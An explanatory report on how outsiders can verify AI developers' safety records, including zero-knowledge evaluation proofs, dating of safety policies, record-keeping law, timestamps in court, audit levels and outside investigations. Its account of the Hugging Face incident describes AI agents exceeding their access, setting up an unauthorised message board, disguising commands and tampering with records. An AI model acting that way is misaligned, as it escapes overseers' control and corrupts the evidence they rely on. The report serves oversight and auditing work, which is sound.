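A zero-knowledge proof can make the same link without trusted hardware. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) convert a model into a long list of arithmetic constraints. For each test question, the developer produces a proof that a model with a given weight hash gave a given answer. The developer publishes the proofs together, and anyone can check them and add up the score without seeing the weights. An additional proof can hide the individual answers and reveal only the total.

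A proof takes much longer to produce than to check. Producing one took 3.1 seconds for an image classifier with 19,800 weights. For a tiny language model with 250,000 weights, it took 2,781 seconds (46 minutes) and required a 219 GB key file, but checking the proof took less than three seconds. A language model also needs a separate proof for every token, so proving a 100-token answer would take 77 hours on one machine, although many machines could work in parallel.

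Proving time grows roughly in proportion to the number of operations. Llama-3.1-8B has 32,000 times as many weights as the tiny model, so proving a single token could take nearly three years if the time grew at the same rate. South and colleagues accept that their system is too slow for frontier models.

Later methods are faster. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) cites a comparison in which one proof system took 50 seconds for a simple network of 15 million weights, while the system underlying South's software took about 275 seconds. Researchers have also produced proofs for GPT-2. But Balan and colleagues found no working system that joins proofs of training, testing and everyday use into one chain. The proofs also generally reveal the model's architecture, which developers may want to keep secret.

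| | Attested audit | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Language model in the test | 8 billion weights, rounded to 4 bits | 250,000 weights |
| Time per token | About half a second | 46 minutes |
| Whom or what users must trust | The maker of the hardware | The mathematics and the software that generates the proofs |
| Can the test tasks stay secret? | Yes | Not in the basic design |

South and colleagues suggest a way to use such proofs after release that takes less computation. The provider answers immediately and only has to prove that an answer came from a model with the same hash as the one in the published test if a customer challenges that answer. If customers challenge one answer in a thousand at random, a provider that secretly serves a different model for all requests will probably be caught within a few thousand answers, but one that switches models for only a handful of requests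 will probably escape.

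## How are safety documents dated, and what does the law require to be kept?

An investigator can sometimes repeat a test or part of a training run to check its record. Safety frameworks and system cards can't be checked this way. An old text looks just like a new one, so dating these documents depends on knowing who else saw them and when. The law could help by making developers keep dated copies, but most rules so far require less.

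### The dates a safety document can have

A safety document can have at least five dates, and developers usually print only one or two of them.

| Date | What happened | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Written | Staff finished the text | Only if somebody outside received a copy or a hash at the time |
| Approved | The board or an executive accepted it | Only from minutes or e-mails, which few people besides a regulator or a court will see |
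| In force | Staff had to start following it | The printed date, yes; whether staff followed it from then on, no |
| Published | Anyone could read it | Yes, from archives, news reports and readers' own copies |
| Revised | The developer changed the text | Yes, if somebody kept the old version |

The cover of version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives one date, 24 February 2026, when the policy took effect. The board has to approve every change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, but the document doesn't give the approval date. The board may have approved the text in January or on the day before it took effect.

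A document can also be in force for weeks before outsiders see it. Anthropic (2026) released a policy internally in February 2026 on how staff can report breaches of the framework, and posted it publicly on 24 March. Outsiders know about the delay only because Anthropic disclosed it.

The publication time shown on an article can also be wrong. In May 2025, TIME published an article about Claude Opus 4 before Anthropic had announced the model, then temporarily took it down. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Lovely (2025) noticed that the restored article was marked 6:45 a.m. Pacific time but had not reappeared until 9:45. The likely cause is a time zone mix-up, since US Eastern time is three hours ahead.

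### What change logs, archives and trackers catch

A *change log* is the developer's list of what it changed in each version. Anthropic has two, one inside the policy document and one on its website, and they don't always match. In 2023 the company promised to define ASL-4, a level for more dangerous models, by the time one of its models reached the level below, ASL-3. It dropped this promise in March 2025. The change log inside version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* records the decision and the company's reason, that the promise would add unnecessary complexity. The change log on the website lists only a new commitment to reconsider all the thresholds whenever the company upgrades its safeguards.

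Two months later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, and Lovely reported that the company may have abandoned its promise. Lovely later corrected the article to add that the website linked to a *redline*, a copy with the edits marked, that showed the change. The change had been public all along, but a reader who relied on the website's summary would have missed it. Anthropic also objected that its current policy does set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the 2023 promise had also covered detailed warning-sign tests.

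A web archive is better evidence because an outsider makes the copies. The best known is the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which labels every copy with the time of capture and lets anyone request a new one. Like a timestamp, a capture shows only that the contents existed by that time. If the developer makes an edit and reverses it between two captures, the archive won't show it. An archive can also lack the document itself, because most frameworks and system cards are PDF files, and a copy of a page that links to a PDF doesn't necessarily include the PDF.

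Trackers regularly check selected web pages and report changes. One of them, the Midas Project's Watchtower, also compares what companies do with what their policies require. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes its findings on xAI, which published a draft framework in February 2025 and a fuller one in August, six months after its own deadline. The August version barred the company from deploying any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on that test. Nobody disputes that the rule came before the release, but xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model, and timestamps can't settle that question.

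Some readers compare versions by hand. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* compared versions 1.0 and 2.0 of Anthropic's policy and pointed out that the older version had covered "containment", including the risk that a model might copy itself out of the company's systems. The newer one covered only security. Such comparisons catch changes of meaning that an automatic tracker would report as a few altered words.

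### Reconstructing version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy

The dates below come from Anthropic's website and, for version 3.4, from the change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* itself.

| Version | In force | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Less prescriptive tests; six months between rounds of testing, up from three |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New capability thresholds; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
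| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI that automates AI research; Anthropic states that it may still pause whenever it sees fit |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
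| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Five changes, including another revision of the AI research threshold |

There is strong evidence that Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced it in a post with that date, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the independent research organisation GovAI, gives the same release date.

It takes more work to find out what changed. The change log devotes two sentences to version 3.0, one calling it a comprehensive rewrite and the other linking to the announcement. Anthropic's website offers redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 but not for 3.0, the version with the largest changes. A reader therefore has to compare the full documents, which shows at least four important differences:

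- *Pausing.* In version 2.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 commits it to delay in only two situations: when it has a clear lead over its competitors, or when all of them have strong safety measures that it has yet to match.
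- *Safeguards.* Earlier versions listed the controls that each level required. Anthropic now separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.
- *Reporting.* The company has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a roadmap of its safety goals.
- *Notice.* Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to update the public text before a change took effect. Version 3.0 lets it publish on the effective date itself, so readers may get no notice at all.

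Anthropic says it made the first two changes because a developer that pauses alone may let companies with weaker protections set the pace. A footnote in version 2.2 already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. A reader who had only version 3.0 and news reports about it could easily think the earlier promise had been unconditional.

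Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a threshold called AI R&D-4, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out. Two weeks later version 3.0 took effect, and none of its four thresholds has that definition. It is unclear from the public dates whether Anthropic had planned the rewrite long before it tested the model or whether the difficulty of ruling out the threshold hastened it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote that it had created "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though according to Gallagher he did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

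Similarly, Anthropic relaxed the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025 and released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard, eight days later. Anthropic said the threats in question did not call for protection against such insiders. In both cases, timestamped drafts and test results could show which came first, while the published versions show only when the new rules took effect.

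### The changing page of the GPT-5 system card

The web page for OpenAI's GPT-5 system card changed at least four times in three weeks during August and September 2026. ConductAtlas (2026), a tracker of company documents, saved the versions.

| Version captured | Difference |
|---|---|
| 21 August, 00:09 UTC | Starting point; the related articles include one on "zero data retention" |
| 27 August, 00:09 UTC | New link to "The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead", dated 26 August |
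| 5 September | "Zero data retention" link gone; a link to "Path to Astra" replaced by a safety overview of GPT-6 Astra |
| 7 September | Hugging Face link gone |
| 9 September | Heading gone from the opening line; three links replaced by articles dated 6 to 8 September |

The captures set limits on when each edit happened. OpenAI could not have linked to the Hugging Face article before it existed, and ConductAtlas had captured the link by 00:09 UTC on 27 August. If the date on the article is right, OpenAI added the link on 26 August or in the first nine minutes of 27 August UTC. The link to "Path to Astra" was not in the 27 August capture, so OpenAI must have added it between that capture and the change ConductAtlas recorded on 5 September.

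The full sequence of entries suggests that the links changed because they belong to a "Keep reading" list, which the website probably fills with recent articles. By 9 September, all three articles that ConductAtlas listed as new were at most three days old. ConductAtlas also reported that the passage on biological risk stayed the same when the Hugging Face link disappeared. Somebody who read only the entry for 7 September might conclude that OpenAI had removed an embarrassing incident from a safety document. ConductAtlas itself viewed a similar change to the GPT-5.5 card with some suspicion, describing it as a shift away from "specific prior security incidents".

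These captures have limits as evidence. The captured page has only 13 or 14 sentences, whereas the full GPT-5 system card is a PDF of dozens of pages, so a change to the PDF might not show up. ConductAtlas publishes a hash for each version, but on its own website, so anyone who doubts the tracker needs a copy from somebody else.

Google may have released an update to Gemini 3 Deep Think before publishing the model card (its name for a system card) for the underlying model. The update came out on 12 February 2026 and scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing safety tests therefore applied. It later added that it had run further tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep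 Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which would mean that users had the new model for seven days before its card appeared. The two release dates are easy to confirm from public sources. Gallagher's inference is plausible, but only Google's internal records could confirm it.

### What the law requires developers to keep

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on records, mainly for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider must write technical documentation before it puts the system on the market and keep it for ten years afterwards. The documentation must include test logs and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. The system must also record events automatically. The provider and the business using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection,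 provide otherwise. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the logs must include the start and end time of each use.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as toys.

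The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Claude, and these began to apply in August 2025. The developer must keep up-to-date documentation of how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy for ten years after the model reaches the market. The requirement to keep documentation up to date does not ensure that earlier versions survive, since a developer can meet it by overwriting last year's text.

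The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can use to show that they comply with the Act, closes part of this gap. Companies that sign it agree to keep earlier versions of their model documentation until ten years after the model's release. Those with the most capable models must also give each revision of their safety framework a version number, a date and an explanation, and send the framework to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. This last duty may be the most useful for dating, because it gives a copy to a body the developer doesn't control.

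The code is also unusual in requiring records to be protected from changes, but only from "unintended alterations". A backup and restricted access would satisfy this requirement, but neither prevents the company from rewriting its own records. Anthropic warns in version 3.0 of its policy that future AI systems might manipulate the evidence about their own safety. For AI that can automate research, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical development work, but it doesn't explain in detail how it would make them tamper-evident.

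California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it. A company that removes sensitive passages from these documents must keep the unredacted information for five years. The law also forbids materially false statements about whether a developer follows its framework. This would probably cover a false date if compliance depended on the date. Gallagher doubts that the maximum fine of $1 million per violation deters companies of this size.

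These duties may not cover Anthropic's better-known safety document, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Gallagher, Anthropic published a separate and much thinner Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 just before the law took effect, and the Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. If so, the 30-day rule applies to the compliance framework, but public notice of changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy depends on Anthropic's own promise.

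New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 dealt with dates more directly than California's law does. It would have required developers to keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol, with the date of every revision, for as long as they deployed the model and five years after that. It would also have required them to record their tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. Legislators then amended the act to bring it closer to California's law, so these provisions need to be checked against the amended text. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, which gives developers a practical reason to keep dated records they can show an auditor.

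| Rules | Keep records? | Date them? | Protect them against alteration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Documentation for ten years, logs for at least six months | Test reports need a date and a signature | No specific rule for logs |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Current documentation; ten years for a foreign developer's EU representative | The documentation includes the release date | No |
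| EU code of practice | Earlier versions of model documentation, for ten years | Version number and date for each framework revision | Only against unintended changes |
| California SB 53 | Unredacted information for five years | Only indirectly, through publication deadlines | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | For the time of deployment plus five years | Date of each revision | No |

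None of the rules in the table requires a date from an outside service, so a developer could comply with all of them by using the clock on its own computers.

### Where a false date would pay

Legal deadlines can give developers a reason to backdate a model's release. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, while newer models have to comply from the start. A developer that released a model in September 2025 would gain almost two years to comply if it could make the release appear to have happened in July.

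A public launch would be hard to backdate because customers and journalists would remember the real date. A developer could more easily claim that it had supplied the model privately to a few customers in July. It could also claim that a model it had trained from scratch was a version of an older one. This could benefit the developer because the European Commission's guidelines treat further training by the same developer as part of the original model's life, which begins with the main training run. The ancestry tests described earlier could contradict the claim if an investigator had both models' weights.

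The high-risk rules create a similar incentive. For most systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, the duties begin only if the design later changes significantly. A provider might therefore backdate a redesign to before the rules applied.

Other rules give developers a reason to claim a later date. In California, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, and New York's limit is 72 hours. Discovery happens inside the company, so dating it a week later could make a late report appear on time. The weak evidence for when OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach matters for the same reason.

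Companies can also be tempted to misdate records to comply with their own rules. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished some tests three days after the three-month limit in its own policy. It could probably have hidden such a short delay, so the admission is some evidence that it recorded the date honestly. Version 2.0 of the policy then extended the limit to six months.

### What a timestamp is worth in court

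Under the EU's eIDAS regulation on electronic identification and trust services, a court may not reject a timestamp merely because it is electronic. If the timestamp is *qualified*, the court also presumes that its date and time are accurate and that the data have not changed since. A qualified timestamp must come from a provider that a national authority has approved and that is audited at least every two years. The provider must use a time source linked to Coordinated Universal Time and sign or seal the timestamp. Most such services follow the RFC 3161 standard, but following it does not make a timestamp qualified. A free service such as OpenTimestamps can still provide evidence, but the party relying on it has to convince the court that the method works.

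Under a 2024 amendment, courts presume that records in a qualified electronic ledger are in the right chronological order and that nobody has altered them. This could help an AI developer show that a threshold came before a test. The presumption does not cover an ordinary transparency log unless a qualified provider runs it as such a ledger.

US federal courts have no equivalent presumption for the date. A party must first show that a record is what the party says it is, and since December 2017 two rules of evidence have made this easier for electronic records. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify in writing that a computer process, such as a timestamping system, produces accurate results. Under Rule 902(14), they can certify that a copy matches the original, normally by comparing hashes. The party must give its opponent reasonable notice and a chance to inspect the record and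 the certificate. The certificate replaces a witness who would otherwise have to testify about the technology, but a judge or jury still decides how much the record proves.

Some states go further. Vermont, for example, presumes that the date a record was entered in a blockchain is correct if a qualified person supplies a sworn statement. The presumption does not cover the truth of the record's contents.

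Archived web pages need similar support. In *United States v. Gasperini* (2018), a federal appeals court accepted Wayback Machine copies after an Internet Archive employee testified about how the archive makes them. In *Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring* (2022), another appeals court held that a judge should not have accepted an archived page as beyond dispute without such evidence. A regulator that wants to prove when a system card changed should therefore ask the archive for a sworn statement rather than rely on a screenshot.

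Suppose the developer in the invented example obtains a qualified timestamp for its threshold file on 12 March, while the text is still dated 1 March. The presumption covers only 12 March. Even if the timestamp were dated 1 March, a regulator could still argue that the service had failed, for example because its clock was wrong or it had lost its qualified status by that day. In the EU the regulator would have to prove this, because of the presumption. The regulator could also argue that staff had stamped a draft that nobody had approved. Even with the presumption, a qualified timestamp, like any other, doesn't show that the file's contents are true, that there are no rival versions or that no test runs are missing.

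In a US court, the regulator could also object that the record is hearsay, a statement made outside court and used to prove that its contents are true. Business records are an exception if somebody with knowledge made them at or near the time of the events, as a regular part of the work. A log that software writes during every training run has a good chance of qualifying, but a history that staff compile after a lawsuit begins probably does not. The developer cannot raise the hearsay objection when a regulator uses the developer's own statements against it, so a careful log may help the regulator more than the developer.

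## How far can outsiders check records that the developer supplies?

A regulator who demands a developer's log can confirm that nobody has altered it since outside witnesses countersigned it. The regulator will find it harder to establish whether the log was accurate and complete when the developer wrote it, because the developer chose what went in. To check this, outsiders can inspect the company or compare its records with someone else's. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, but the terms are still in dispute.

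### What cryptography leaves open

*False content.* *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that fetches a weather report from a website. Cryptography can show that the report came from that site, but not that the report is correct. Test records have the same weakness. If checkpoint A completed 24 of the 100 break-in tasks and somebody enters 18, the hash, signature and timestamp will all be valid for the wrong score. An enclave that runs the test and signs the score would prevent this, but the developer could still give the enclave an easier set of tasks.

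If log entries are numbered, outsiders can detect a deleted entry, but they can't detect an event that nobody logged, such as a secret trial of the break-in tasks in February or the training of a second model on other machines.

A developer that holds its own signing key can sign a false record, or later disown an inconvenient one by claiming the key was stolen. With outside timestamps and witnesses, the developer no longer controls the dates, but it still decides what to sign.

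A developer can refuse to open a commitment. Suppose it sent a regulator the hash of a file containing its threshold on 1 March, then declines to produce the file in April. If the developer says that somebody deleted the file by accident, the regulator cannot tell whether the developer is hiding it.

For a short document, the developer could prevent this dispute by giving an encrypted copy to the regulator and the key to a separate custodian. Storing a second copy of a checkpoint costs more, and few developers would want their weights held elsewhere, even encrypted. Refusal could instead carry a consequence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, with arbitration if the two sides disagree.

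Some AI agents can write to the records of their own work, which is another reason to store logs where the agents have no permission to change them.

### Four levels of assurance

An "audited" record can be one that an auditor spent three weeks on or one that several teams monitored for years. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit justifies. The costs below are their own rough estimates.

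| Level | Length and cost | What auditors receive | What they must still assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Access to several versions of a model through its programming interface; a few internal documents; written statements about training | The company's statements are largely true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs; records of computing use; decision records; part of the training data; staff interviews | The samples are representative, and the company isn't actively deceiving them |
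| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, including their weights; training data; detailed logs with cryptographic evidence of their origin; internal messages about safety; authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across all the company's systems; attested hardware; surprise inspections by several independent teams | Nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography |

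In the invented example, an AAL-1 auditor could run the break-in tasks on both checkpoints and notice that B did better than A. But the auditor would probably accept the date on the threshold. At AAL-2 the auditor would repeat a sample of the developer's own tests, read the records of the release decision and check that the audited model was the one in use. These checks should reveal that the developer tested A and released B. They might also reveal that the developer picked the lowest of five scores, since Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-2 audits to detect such selection.

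A secret trial of the tasks in February would be much harder to find. Running a test takes little computing, and the example AAL-3 finding in *Frontier AI Auditing* rules out only hidden training runs above an agreed size. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to detect even fairly small hidden jobs only at AAL-4. That level relies on inspectors who open some of the chips to look for tampering, and on rewards for employees who report undeclared computing.

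In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year, given some investment. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. For the immediate term, they recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 for the leading companies. Even if developers follow this advice, auditors will for now have to assume that the developers are not trying to deceive them.

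### What OpenAI's investigators received

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 led to an unusually detailed public account of outsiders examining a developer's records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did and what was wrong with the evidence.

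OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, mainly about the agents' actions and reasoning. The scope did not include assessing whether OpenAI had investigated the attack properly or checking the claims in OpenAI's own report. The investigators could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems.

The investigators worked with two sets of records. One was a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised, without permission, on an internal server to communicate with each other. The other contained transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI ran a simpler search for agents that had interacted with the board and supplied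 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, bringing the total to about 1,300.

The investigators had two sets of records, so they could test how complete the transcripts were. They picked 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. However, most transcripts were missing some passages, so the investigators had records of only a little over 90% of that activity.

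Auditors could use the same test wherever two systems record the same events. But OpenAI supplied both sets of records, so the test was better suited to finding careless omissions than a coordinated deletion.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times with the time and computing available. The investigators' hour-by-hour account of the attack therefore rests partly on their own estimates. They checked their estimation method against 20 actions for which OpenAI had retrieved exact times. Timestamping each action as it happened would have avoided the need to estimate.

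The attack's end date is better supported than its start date. OpenAI dated the last meaningful attack to 13 July, Hugging Face reported that it cut off access that day, and the transcripts show the agents losing access then. Only OpenAI's statement supports the start date of 26 June. OpenAI chose that date because it was when a model first gained administrator access to the server software, and the investigators had no mandate to check this.

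OpenAI also attested that nobody had redacted the transcripts, and the investigators noticed no evidence to the contrary. But the agents had tampered with some of the records. Over 7% of the transcripts contained commands that the agents had disguised as other commands, though the cases that the investigators found were small experiments. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had gained enough control of the servers to edit it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, but could not rule it out. OpenAI could hardly have planned to protect the board, because it was not supposed to exist, but a witnessed log of every change on the server would have covered it.

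Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents. The agents made mistakes that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. OpenAI provided the analysis with about $400,000 in free computing credits, but METR took no payment.

Six days was also short by METR's own standards. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Such an investigation would also examine whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour, which the August investigation did not.

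### From a summer pilot to embedded assessors

METR and Redwood also each sent a researcher to OpenAI for a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August. According to the broadcaster CNA, the researchers could use internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

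The pilot had stricter rules on publication than the Hugging Face investigation. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but the report opened with a statement on whether the redactions had affected anything important. After the pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

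Evaluators could reduce the harm from such terms by having an outside service timestamp the full report before the developer sees it, if the contract allows this. A court or regulator that later obtained the report could then check that nobody had rewritten the findings since it was timestamped.

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. The table is based on OpenAI's announcement and the AI writer Zvi's commentary on it.

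| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; agreed claims and models only |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run in the first phase; a broader review of monitoring still to be agreed |
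| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | The main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms are the most explicit about evidence. It will see relevant code, data and results from training runs, and can query intermediate checkpoints. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, lists three grounds on which OpenAI may withhold information: technical infeasibility, security and intellectual property. OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable.

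Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an employee said that a manager had written the risk threshold two days after the test. Apollo could report this if OpenAI formally confirmed it or if Apollo found a dated draft that proved it. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

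Under the redaction terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the redaction affects its conclusions. Readers could have to accept a finding on Apollo's authority, without seeing the evidence.

OpenAI also chooses which employees the Apollo team may speak to, though Apollo can suggest others. If anyone else approaches the team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. An auditor might learn from such messages when people really agreed on a threshold.

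Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said the company was retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR said in October that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR covers less than METR had proposed.

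Under the November terms, assessors will see checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, which goes well beyond testing a finished model from outside. But as Zvi points out, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Looking for backdated thresholds is not part of their job, though they might find one by accident.

### Who decides what outsiders may publish?

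Developers have good reasons to restrict access. In its October 2026 report on the negotiations, Reuters said developers feared that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Brundage and colleagues also take the danger of leaks seriously, because thieves have stolen AI research from at least two leading companies. Privacy law and export controls may also limit what a company can share.

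The same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger, which makes the evaluators' work difficult. For instance, the order of a model's training data may be commercially valuable, and it may also show that the model was trained on the test tasks before it was tested. If the developer decides what is confidential, it has some control over which conclusions readers can check. The developer also usually chooses the evaluators and can decline to invite them back.

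Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt acknowledged this pressure. They wrote that they did not want to discourage developers from calling in outsiders after an incident, and that this had influenced their judgement in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stood by their conclusions.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have changed its position towards some evaluators.

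Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was seeking only the removal of confidential information, not approval over the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. This differs from the terms of the summer pilot. In a letter, more than 200 researchers have asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

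Earlier practice gave developers more control. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had the final say over which parts of evaluators' reports appeared in its system cards. Findings from pre-release tests also needed its approval.

Evaluators also relied on what developers told them. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI filled in an "assurance checklist", and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) states that the answers increased METR's confidence that its results were not misleading. But according to Sato, a member of METR's staff, METR redacted the checklist's specific wording, so readers could not see exactly what OpenAI had confirmed. Sato added that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

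Timing can limit a check as much as secrecy does. The UK AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute was unable to verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The outside check therefore covered a configuration that OpenAI had since changed, and the public had to rely on the company's word about the final one.

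Secure computation can ease part of the conflict. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a method that could let Google have a model tested without seeing the evaluator's prompts. This would help an outside body keep break-in tasks secret until the test, but the two sides would still have to agree on what the evaluator may publish.

### Records that the developer does not hold

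A record held by someone other than the developer is most useful if it was made for another purpose, before anyone knew there would be a dispute. Investigators have used some records of this kind.

Victims' logs helped to date both of OpenAI's best-known incidents. Hugging Face's report supports the end date of the July attack, and Services Australia used its own logs to check OpenAI's account of the Medicare breach. Such logs exist only when a model has reached someone else's system, so they would not help detect a backdated threshold.

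Evaluators' logs have also exposed problems. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the limits of a test. Evaluators' public records can also contradict a developer's summary. For example, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists what Apollo assessed for each model. Apollo assessed a "near-final checkpoint" of GPT-5.3-Codex, not the released model. It declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, so a claim that Apollo had cleared that model would be easy to refute.

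Like a customer, an evaluator who reaches a model over the internet normally has only the developer's word for which checkpoint answered.

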